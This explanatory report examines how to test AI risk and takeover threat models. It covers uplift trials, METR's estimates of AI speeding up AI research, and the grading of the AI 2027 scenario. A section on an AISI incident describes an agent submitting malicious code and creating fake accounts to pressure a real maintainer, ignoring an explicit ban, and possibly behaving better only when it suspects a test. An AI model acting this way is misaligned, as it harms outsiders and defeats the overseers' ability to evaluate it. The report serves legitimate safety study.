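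An analyst who multiplied the chances of overcoming each obstacle would probably have dismissed the September 11 plot. The hijackers needed visas, flight training, money, secrecy and a way to take over four planes on one morning. A plot with ten such obstacles, and a 50% chance of overcoming each, would have about a one in 1,000 chance of success. Some of the obstacles did stop people, but the rest of the group went ahead without them. American officials repeatedly refused a visa to one intended hijacker, and an immigration officer in Orlando turned away another man who had probably come to join the plot.

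The hijackers also had four planes. If each team had a 50% chance of hitting its target, there was a 94% chance that at least one would succeed. Three of the four hit their targets. Mueller's arithmetic applies much better to a group with a single bomb than to a group with spare people and several chances.

When the September 11 attacks began, passengers and crews did not expect hijackers to crash the planes. Airlines had taught crews to cooperate because hijackers usually wanted to land and negotiate. Passengers on the fourth plane heard by phone about the earlier crashes and fought back, 71 minutes after the first plane had hit its target. Once passengers knew what the hijackers intended, the method became much harder to repeat.

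### Obstacles that recur and obstacles that expire

Some obstacles recur across cases. Attackers lack people with practical skill, or can't trust the people they have. They struggle to do business with strangers, and they often get only one try at something they couldn't rehearse. Forecasters omit these obstacles more often than they omit shortages of equipment or information, perhaps because listing parts is easier than describing a badly run team.

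None of these is a law of nature. An obstacle holds for a certain kind of attacker at a certain time, and it can expire when a new tool supplies the missing skill, when someone who already has the skill turns hostile, or when defenders stop paying attention. AI agents can now find and exploit software flaws, which changes some obstacles much more than others:

| Obstacle for human attackers | With AI agents |
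|---|---|
| Few people can find and exploit flaws | Much weaker |
| Accomplices may talk or quit | Weaker, since one person can do more alone |
| Each target takes months to study | Probably weaker, but an attacker still needs to know how a particular power station works |
| Practical work needs trained hands | Largely unchanged wherever a person or robot must do it |
| Stolen goods need a buyer | Largely unchanged |
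| Defenders notice and repair the damage | Still there, and defenders have AI agents too |
| A missile would work better | Irrelevant to an attacker who has no missiles |

Curi reports that in a recent campaign against South Korean financial organisations, a single hacker allegedly used Chinese AI models to steal data from tens of thousands of bank customers. The hacker then asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for help finding somewhere to sell it. AI had apparently helped with the break-in, but the thief still needed a buyer. The thieves in Bunn's cases of stolen nuclear material also needed buyers, and none of them seems to have come close to a real sale. Bunn warned that these cases could be misleading, because thieves who already have buyers may be the ones nobody catches.

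The last row of the table limits what anyone can learn from Ukraine. Russia could use missiles when hacking was too slow, so the modest results of its cyberattacks don't show how much damage a criminal or an AI system could do if hacking were its only weapon.

When one obstacle to an attack mostly disappears, the risk can rise much faster than the past record suggests. Suppose ten groups a year try to shut down a city's power for a week. Each has a 10% chance of finding a way in, a 50% chance of staying hidden, a 20% chance of taking control of the equipment and a 10% chance of keeping the power off. An attempt then succeeds one time in 1,000, and the city can expect one such attack a century. If AI raises the chance of finding a way in to 90% and ten times as many groups try, the city can expect nine every ten years, even if the other three obstacles are unchanged. The city had about a 74%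 chance of going thirty years without such an attack under the old numbers, so a record like that is very little evidence about the risk under the new ones.

The numbers are invented, and they leave out the defenders' response. If defenders use the same AI to find and fix the flaws first, the 90% could fall back towards 10%. But repairs take time, especially on old equipment that a power company can't easily switch off. The danger is greatest while attackers have the new tool and defenders are still fixing the flaws.

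## Tests of single steps in AI threat models

Researchers can test whether AI has removed an obstacle by giving an AI model to some people but not others and comparing how they do. They can also observe AI agents in a simulated setting. Researchers have tested three steps that often appear in AI threat models: AI helps novices with dangerous laboratory work, AI speeds up AI research, and AI agents take harmful actions that nobody asked for. Some of the results contradict what forecasters expected, but the researchers rarely said in advance what result would count against the step they were testing.

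### How partial validation works

Jackson and colleagues suggest using randomised trials to check parts of a risk model, and they call this an underexplored direction. One suitable kind is the uplift trial, which compares how well people do a task with and without help from an AI model. The procedure would go roughly like this:

1. The modellers write down their estimate for one step, such as the chance that a novice hacker with AI help breaks into a company's network.
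2. Researchers run a trial of that step.
3. The modellers compare the result with their estimate.
4. They update the estimate and recalculate the total risk.

The third step has to come before the fourth because, once the modellers have put the trial's figure into the model, the model matches the trial automatically, and comparing them no longer tests the original estimate.

Jackson and colleagues also describe two checks that need no experiment. The first is sensitivity analysis, which means changing one input at a time to see how much the prediction changes. Suppose a model assumes that ten groups a year attack a bank, that each has a 50% chance of getting in, and that one intruder in ten goes unnoticed long enough to steal something. The model predicts 0.5 thefts a year. If the chance of getting in could be anything from 40% to 60%, the prediction ranges only from 0.4 to 0.6. If the chance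 of going unnoticed could be anything from 1% to 50%, it ranges from 0.05 to 2.5, so a trial of detection would be much more useful than a trial of break-ins.

Second, modellers can check whether the inputs rank the same in importance when different experts supply the numbers. They can measure importance with Shapley values, which average the difference each input makes over every order in which the inputs could be added.

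A model can pass both checks and still be badly wrong. Suppose the bank encrypts its data, and only one intruder in ten can read it. The true rate of useful thefts is then a tenth of the prediction. Neither check would reveal the missing step, because every expert estimated the same three numbers, and varying those numbers doesn't show that a fourth is needed. Similarly, the 1975 reactor study gave too little weight to fire, and varying its pump failure rates would not have exposed that error. Jackson and colleagues accept that these checks don't guarantee accuracy, and value them mainly for showing where the uncertainty is concentrated.

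### Help for novices in a biology laboratory

Much of the debate over AI and biological weapons is about whether a chatbot can replace laboratory experience. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The participants worked alone in a laboratory in Massachusetts for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI, and the other 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off.

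Using a harmless virus, the participants attempted five tasks that together represent making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks. The researchers had assumed success rates when they planned the trial, and experts and skilled forecasters had predicted the actual rates in a companion study.

| Completed the core tasks | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
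|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI succeeded. If their true chance of success had been 27%, as forecast, a result that low would have happened about one time in a million. A threat model that used the forecasters' figure for this step would have to divide it by five, which would also divide its estimate of the total risk by five.

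The trial provides much less evidence about how far AI improves a novice's chances. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the forecasters' figure of 2.3. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success.

There were signs of a smaller benefit. In growing cells, one of the core tasks, 69% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55% of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate stages, and a larger share of the AI group reached the stage in 21 of them. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. That range is consistent with a threat model in which AI doubles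 a novice's chances, but probably not with one in which AI triples them.

Experts had expected growing cells to be hard because it
depends on tacit knowledge that people usually learn from a mentor, but more than half of the trial's participants without AI managed it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, so perhaps videos had already made this skill easier to learn before chatbots arrived. Participants had more trouble with a task that involved choosing the right DNA fragments, where the AI models often gave wrong answers.

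Hong and colleagues registered their main measure before the trial began and their analysis plan before they knew who was in which group. This stopped them from picking whichever result looked best. But they had registered a test for an improvement, and failing to find one doesn't show that there is none. To refute the step, they would have needed to name the largest benefit that would be harmless and then show that the real benefit was smaller. They point out that nobody agrees on how much help would matter. By a rough calculation, if the limit were a doubling and AI made no difference, a trial would need about 600 people in each group to have a 90% chance of ruling out a doubling.

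It is also unclear whether real novices would do better or worse than the participants. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. But participants had only eight weeks and couldn't study outside the sessions, and some of them hardly used the AI. The AI models tested are also out of date. Hong and colleagues mention newer systems built for biology that make fewer errors in analysing genetic sequences, one of the weak points in 2025, and warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

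### AI speeding up AI research

In many takeover threat models, AI speeds up AI research so much that systems become far more capable before anyone has learned to control them. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested a small part of this in a randomised trial. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers took 19% longer when allowed to use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

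The trial contradicted a prediction the programmers had made in advance, so it tested that prediction well. It was a weaker test of the threat model, because the step concerns AI research done with whatever models exist at the time, while the programmers were using early-2025 tools on software they already knew thoroughly. Also, nobody had said what result would count against the larger claim.

Repeating the trial was difficult. When METR (2026) ran a newer study, programmers had become so used to AI that they avoided submitting tasks they might have to do without it. Suppose AI halves the time for five of a programmer's ten tasks and makes no difference to the other five. If she holds back the first five, the trial will show no benefit from AI. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, hoping that more people will agree to work without AI.

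Asking people how much AI helps them is easier, but their answers can be far off, as the 2025 trial showed. In a report on a survey of AI use, METR (2026) adds that people may use AI to do extra tasks that weren't worth doing before, in which case the value of their work increases less than their speed. In May 2026, METR (2026) also reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, and METR criticised how the questions were framed.

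METR then measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining the company, with access to internal data and about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main measure, a combined index of benchmark scores, gave 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, it got 1.4.

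A faster pace doesn't by itself show that AI is the cause, since the company might have bought more computers or hired more people. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. If the overall pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times.

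Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The assessment also had no control group, so it can't isolate the effect of AI as a randomised trial could. It is still better evidence about the threat model than the 2025 trial, because it concerns AI research at a leading company with recent models.

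The two studies also measured different things. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, explains why doubling the pace of overall progress would require a much larger boost to researchers' productivity. Progress depends on computing power as well as better methods, so methods would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, the required increase in labour productivity is the square of the increase in the pace of methods, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find, which brings her estimate to about ten times. Anthropic staff informally report a boost of about twelve times, which is consistent with that estimate. But self-reports of this kind were wrong in 2025, and Cotra's estimate depends heavily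 on how much experiments matter.

This step, unlike the others, had a numerical threshold set in advance, because Anthropic's July 2026 safety policy included one for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

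It is clear what would meet the threshold, but much less clear what would show that it hasn't been met. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes 2, so the index alone can't show whether the pace of progress has doubled. An interval entirely below 2 would show that it hadn't, but the company would still meet the threshold if it expected the pace to double. To refute the step itself, METR would have had to find that the pace hadn't changed, or that something other than AI explained the increase.

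Few companies have done even this much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition.

### Harmful actions by AI agents

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing AI agents on a hacking challenge, with access to the open internet and some safety filters turned off. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The institute found that no real-world harm resulted.

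A single case is enough to show that AI agents sometimes do such things, and no number of uneventful runs could have refuted that claim. Explaining why the agent did it is harder. Mythos 5 had described the maintainer in its written reasoning as a simulated character in the test. If this was an honest mistake, better information should have prevented the attack.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident with a simulator in place of the internet. An agent on a long task works partly from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added as many as 16 pieces of information to that summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was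 outside the task. But it still attacked in every run, including those with all 16 additions.

The researchers then added a section to the summary that said not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The explicit ban worked far better than evidence that someone would be hurt, but not well enough to rely on. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

These results count strongly against an honest mistake as the full explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model used a form of motivated reasoning, reaching whatever conclusion would let it finish the task. They found many invalid arguments that the maintainer was simulated and none that he was real. They admit that their evidence about the cause is indirect, since they don't know how Anthropic trained the model. The replays were well suited to refuting an honest mistake, but the team's initial questions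 didn't specify an attack rate that would settle the matter.

The team also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges to see whether the incident was a one-off. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%. The other six ranged from 0% to 8%. Anthropic's models later than Mythos 5 were at 1% or less.

That improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the later models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their conduct. Suppose a model attacks half the time when it suspects nothing and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 98% of runs, researchers will see it attack in only 1% of all runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training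 or awareness of the test explains the difference. To show that the newer models are safe, researchers would need to find a low attack rate in runs where the model suspects nothing. Those runs would be hard to identify, because a model's written reasoning may not reveal every suspicion.

Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse than it would in real use. GPT-6 Astra described its tool results as fabricated in its reasoning in 89% of runs, and it might behave differently if it thought the targets were real. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating bad conduct in such tests as important evidence, partly because some models also describe their surroundings as simulated in real use.

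OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but its reasoning mostly referred to practical barriers rather than harm or the limits of the task. A more capable model might get past those barriers. A 0% result can also miss rare attacks. A model that attacks in one task in 10,000 would have a 97% chance of completing 300 test runs without an attack.

For a takeover threat model, the motive matters as much as the rate. Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 was probably trying to complete its assigned task. A takeover usually requires an AI system that pursues control over a long period, against people trying to stop it. The incident shows that an agent may ignore limits that get in its way, but it is much weaker evidence that an agent would have a lasting aim of gaining control.

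### From single steps to the whole chain

Written tests are cheaper than trials with people, but they can be a poor substitute. AI models were already outscoring experts on written biology tests when Hong and colleagues found little benefit from AI in the laboratory. Jackson and colleagues explain that developers design most evaluations to be repeatable and to compare models, whereas a risk model requires evidence of what happens when people use AI against opponents who adapt. METR's index has a similar limit, since well-specified tasks are probably easier for AI than deciding which research to pursue.

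Results also go out of date, some sooner than others. Even if a trial finds that AI models can't help with a task, the next generation may be able to. A finding that they can help will usually stay true for as long as people have access to those models. Findings about how models behave can change in either direction, because developers can train a habit away or accidentally introduce a new one. Jackson and colleagues would therefore update a risk model both on a fixed schedule and when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI model.

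Because AI capabilities tend to rise together, a test of one step is also evidence about the others. Suppose a new model is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of managing each of three steps, or weak, with a 10% chance. Before any test, the model has a 50% chance of managing each step. If it then passes the first step, it is probably strong, and its chance of managing both of the others is 73%. A modeller who treats the steps as independent would put that chance at 25%.

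A model could pass a test of every step and still fail at the whole chain. In the biology trial, participants received ready-made materials for the last core task instead of using what they had made earlier, so an earlier mistake couldn't ruin that task as it could in a real project. The tests may also involve different AI systems. It would be wrong to combine one model's skill with another's tendency to attack unless a single system has both or the two can work together.

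Testing steps separately also leaves out what happens between them, including how defenders respond. In the July incident, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it. A threat model built only from the agents' success rates would omit this response. But a future agent might hide its activity better, so the speed of the response needs testing too.

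## AI scenarios graded against events

If a scenario includes dates, readers can compare it with what happens, without an experiment. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI might go from clumsy assistants to superintelligence in under three years. Its stated goal was predictive accuracy, and it includes many numbers so that people can later check who was right.

The scenario's early predictions have been fairly accurate. But people who reject the takeover at the end predicted much the same for the early years, so this accuracy is weak evidence that the takeover will happen.

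### How likely the authors thought it was

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AI speeds up its own research. In early 2027, China steals the company's best model. By the end of that year, OpenBrain has superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at every cognitive task. Staff find signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, OpenBrain keeps racing, and the AI kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months, and people keep control of the AI.

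The authors never expected events to follow *AI 2027* exactly. They had to pick one set of goals for the AI, and co-author Eli Lifland recalled in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that they gave those goals perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for the sudden acceleration, but their median dates were later. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more readable, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, which would mean events had about an 80% chance of moving more slowly.

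### How they arrived at 65%

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario's predictions for 2025. For each quantitative prediction, it estimated how fast events were moving compared with the scenario. For example, the scenario has the leading company worth $500 billion by June 2025, less than three months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months, so the organisation estimated that events were moving at 44% of the scenario's speed on this measure.

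The other results varied a lot:

- SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems. The best score was about 72% at the start, and the authors predicted 85% by mid-2025. The best model managed 74.5%, which is about a fifth of the predicted gain.
- The authors predicted that the leading company would be earning $18 billion a year by the end of 2025. OpenAI was earning about $20 billion.
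- AI's effect on the speed of AI research scored only 17%. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo explained that they had overestimated this effect at the starting point. Suppose they thought AI was making research 1.3 times as fast in April 2025 and would reach 1.5 times, but it really went from 1.1 to 1.3. The effect grew as much as they expected, but it only got to where they thought it had started.

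The overall figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. Across individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. Grouping the predictions into categories and giving each category equal weight produced 58–66%, which the authors reported as roughly 65%. In an invented example, if seven computing predictions are at 100% and eight others, in four categories, are at 50%, the average prediction is at 73% but the average category is at 60%, because computing makes up nearly half of the predictions but only one of the five categories.

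The authors preferred the lower figure because they think computing power is a weaker indicator of the pace of AI progress than their other measures. Their main uncertainty is how capable a given amount of computing power will make AI. Their choice is reasonable, and it made their own score worse, but a critic or an admirer could defend the higher figure just as well.

A similar problem arose with METR's measure of how long a programming task AI can complete 80% of the time. Actual progress was 104% of the pace expected from a typical run of the authors' 2025 model, but only 66% of the pace expected from the curve they had published, which contained an error.

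The authors also used the 65% figure to adjust their forecast. The scenario has 1.75 years of AI progress between April 2025 and the start of 2027. At 65% speed, that progress would take 2.7 years, so the explosive progress the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

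Most of the predictions without numbers also seemed to be on pace, though the authors admit that some were easy because they were already true in April 2025. The scenario clearly overestimated the gap between companies. It puts OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the authors judged that the real lead was two months at most.

### Forecasts that moved both ways

During 2025 the authors revised their forecasts toward slower progress, and in 2026 they revised them toward faster progress. The table shows their median dates for the arrival of AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it.

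| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the April change came mainly from faster growth in the length of programming tasks that AI could complete. Kokotajlo also cut the task length he thought this milestone required from three years of human work to one year, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him so much.

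Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) graded the scenario again in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and got 70–90%. This isn't directly comparable with the February score, because the AI Futures Project had dropped some predictions. The SWE-bench miss no longer counted, but neither did the computing predictions for late 2025, so it is hard to say whether the change raised or lowered the score.

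The forecasts now explicitly assume that AI will develop as fast as is technically feasible. This is easier to model, but it leaves out important obstacles such as new laws, so the forecasts won't count as wrong if a law delays AI by three years.

The biggest change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI's own contribution to this speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. They all now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down. In August, even Kokotajlo had given this only a 50% chance before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

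In August, the fastest version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. The result is therefore evidence against the model as well as against slow forecasts. The forecasters looked for the mistake but reached no firm conclusion. One of their new forecasts still uses the same model, limited to the runs that match METR's estimate, and has a median date of February 2027. Their simpler extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

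Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks the update went too far. Anthropic may have given its researchers much more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the speed-up. He also doubts staff reports that AI makes them 12 times as fast. By his calculation, if AI made researchers even 7 times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of them to losing its AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, they typically said they would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep the latest AI rather than go back to an older model, which he calculates implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. The two companies may differ, and the OpenAI question compared the latest AI with older AI rather than with no AI. Still, his objection is a good reason not to put much weight on the exact dates.

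### What outsiders found

An independent tracker follows 53 of the scenario's predictions. In one 2026 count, it listed 14 as confirmed, 3 ahead of schedule, 10 on track, 4 behind, 13 emerging and 9 not yet testable. So 27 of the 44 testable predictions, or 61%, were confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track. But the tracker has no category for failed predictions, so one that never comes true can stay "behind" indefinitely.

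The tracker's creator noticed that predictions about security and government tended to come true early, while predictions about AI's abilities were running late. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) gives the example of an AI in the scenario that is trained to write code and becomes a good hacker as a side effect. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that this had happened with Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious software flaws. The prediction was specific and had been written down a year earlier, so it can fairly be counted as correct.

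Other parallels are looser. In the scenario, the government has people sympathetic to AI safety removed from OpenBrain. In February 2026, the US defence secretary labelled the whole of Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop some limits on how the military could use its AI, and a judge later blocked the decision. A reader who already knows about this dispute can easily see the scenario as a prediction of it. FutureSearch's reviewer admits he can't measure how many of the story's details were right.

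FutureSearch's forecasters are useful judges because they had worked on the original timelines forecast and disagreed with it. They expected slower progress, with a median date of 2032 for AI that could outdo the best programmers, and named three obstacles: research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. All three appeared in some form, but it is much less clear that they slowed progress.

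The research bottlenecks did exist in 2025. AI helped a lot with coding but much less with the rest of AI research, and the AI Futures Project guessed that no company had done a training run much larger than one from February 2025. If METR is right, the bottlenecks had eased by late 2026, at least at Anthropic.

Companies also put a lot of effort into products. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI to change the world gradually, as electricity did, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that OpenAI designed GPT-5 more for usability than for a leap in ability. But product sales also pay for research, so the effort spent on products may not have been an obstacle.

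In the Anthropic dispute, the US government intervened to remove limits on AI, not to slow it down. An author who lists "government intervention" as an obstacle should therefore specify what kind of intervention they mean.

After a year, FutureSearch's reviewer still thought all three obstacles were real but was less sure how much they would matter. He moved his forecast only from 2032 to 2031. He also pointed out that China, which has a major role in the scenario, had been almost absent from events.

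### How other AI forecasts have scored

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. Each prediction specifies an event or threshold. The report never changes the wording afterwards, and publicly grades its own predictions the next year. Of the 69 predictions graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partly right predictions.

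These rules are stricter than a pace figure. Under them, the $500 billion valuation would have been a miss, although OpenAI reached it only four months late. Many of the report's own missed predictions were also just too early. One, made in 2018, was that access to Asian chipmakers would become part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year. Chips were at the centre of the trade war by 2022.

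Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress by the end of 2025. Their median forecast was nearly exact for a very hard mathematics test (40%, against a result of 40.7%), too high for SWE-bench Verified (88% against 81%) and too low for a hacking test (62% against 82%). They also expected three leading companies to be earning a combined $16 billion a year, but the actual figure was $30 billion.

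The survey also asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents who expected this by 2030 were about as accurate on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared experts with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Both groups underestimated near-term progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. On average, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by then, and experts 8.6%. But the institute found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on extinction.

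More recent forecasts have also mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with about 18 months of progress. Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, AI experts less so, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026. Todd counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the period.

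Forecasters have generally been better at predicting AI technology than how people would respond to it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 was very accurate about AI itself but mostly wrong about its social effects. The State of AI Report's predictions scored 63% on research and 38% on geopolitics, counting partial hits as half, though only four were about geopolitics. The largest error in *AI 2027* was overestimating how much the public would care about AI, at least on the survey its team had chosen as the measure. The scenario also predicted that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026, but the team saw no sign of this by August.

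This matters for the takeover part because many obstacles to a takeover are human responses. The scenario's ending depends on how a committee votes, whether officials trust the AI, and whether two rival governments make a deal. A good score on benchmarks is weak evidence of how any of these would turn out.

### Which claims events can check

| Claim | Date in the scenario | What events can show |
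|---|---|---|
| AI agents appear but few people use them | Mid-2025 | Graded: right |
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified | Mid-2025 | Graded: wrong |
| The leading company earns $18 billion a year | Late 2025 | Graded: right |
| China merges its AI projects | Mid-2026 | Graded: had not happened by August 2026 |
| AI makes AI software research 1.9 times as fast | End of 2026 | Partly graded: the authors now think AI's effect is ahead of schedule, but others dispute the size |
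| China steals the leading AI model | Early 2027 | Open, and a theft could stay secret |
| AI fully automates coding | Early 2027 | Open |
| Someone leaks evidence that AI is sabotaging safety research | 2027 | Open |
| AI becomes superintelligent | End of 2027 | Open |
| Robots build large numbers of robots | 2028 | Open, and easy to see |
| AI secretly gives its successors its own goals | From late 2027 | Too late, unless someone catches it |
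| American and Chinese AI systems make a deal that secretly serves them both | 2028 | Too late, unless someone catches it |
| People can no longer overrule the AI | By 2030 | Too late |
| AI kills nearly everyone | 2030 | Too late |

All the predictions graded so far concern events before AI becomes superhuman. The claims that make this a takeover scenario are all in the last four rows. Correct early predictions can still make those claims more likely, but only if the early events were less likely under rival views.

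Suppose a reader gives the fast view behind *AI 2027* a 30% chance of being right and a slower rival view 70%. She thinks a takeover has a 50% chance if the fast view is right and no chance otherwise, so she starts at 15%. The fast view gave the early milestones a 60% chance, and they happen. What she should believe next depends on the rival view:

| Chance the rival view gave the milestones | Chance the fast view is right, afterwards | Chance of takeover, afterwards |
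|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 15% |
| 50% | 34% | 17% |
| 10% | 72% | 36% |

The actual rivals were close to the first two rows. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* describes a two-day workshop in July 2025 where people from both sides looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none. Both thought AI could match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and expected the world to look much the same in early 2029. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a sudden breakthrough in AI's abilities shouldn't count against their view, because they expect the effects to be slow even if abilities grow quickly.

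The last row of the table applies to people who expected AI progress to stall. Their view has become much less plausible since 2024, so a reader who had relied on it should now think a takeover more likely.

Lifland does expect some evidence to separate the two main views before AI matches top human experts, but he worries that people will miss it because none of it will be decisive. The speed-up at Anthropic may be an early example. In their joint article, both sides wrote that automating part of AI research would speed up the whole, "but not dramatically so", because something else would become the bottleneck. If the pace of progress really has doubled mainly because of AI, both sides were too cautious, and the doubling is harder to reconcile with the view that expects slower progress.

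But Tadepalli points out that many people who doubt the scenario mainly dispute a different step. They doubt that AI which is superhuman at AI research will soon be superhuman at everything else, since that may require data from outside the laboratory. Faster AI research at one company is not evidence about whether those broader abilities will soon follow.

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions bears more directly on a takeover. They think AI won't become much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In the AI Futures Project's racing ending, the AI uses superhuman persuasion to smooth its release into the economy. The two views therefore differ on an ability that researchers could measure before any takeover.

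## The dispute over whether AI takeover scenarios can be falsified

So far, events have tested only the parts of *AI 2027* that come before its takeover. Critics complain that takeover arguments in general predict what superintelligent AI will do but almost nothing that people could observe sooner. This complaint is strongest against claims about what AI systems secretly want, and weaker against arguments split into steps.

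### The charge

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue at length in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that AI takeover scenarios cannot be falsified. They have a stake in the answer because they founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and their critics tell them that this will destroy the world. They criticize *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The book argues that AI trained with anything like today's methods will have goals very different from ours and, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

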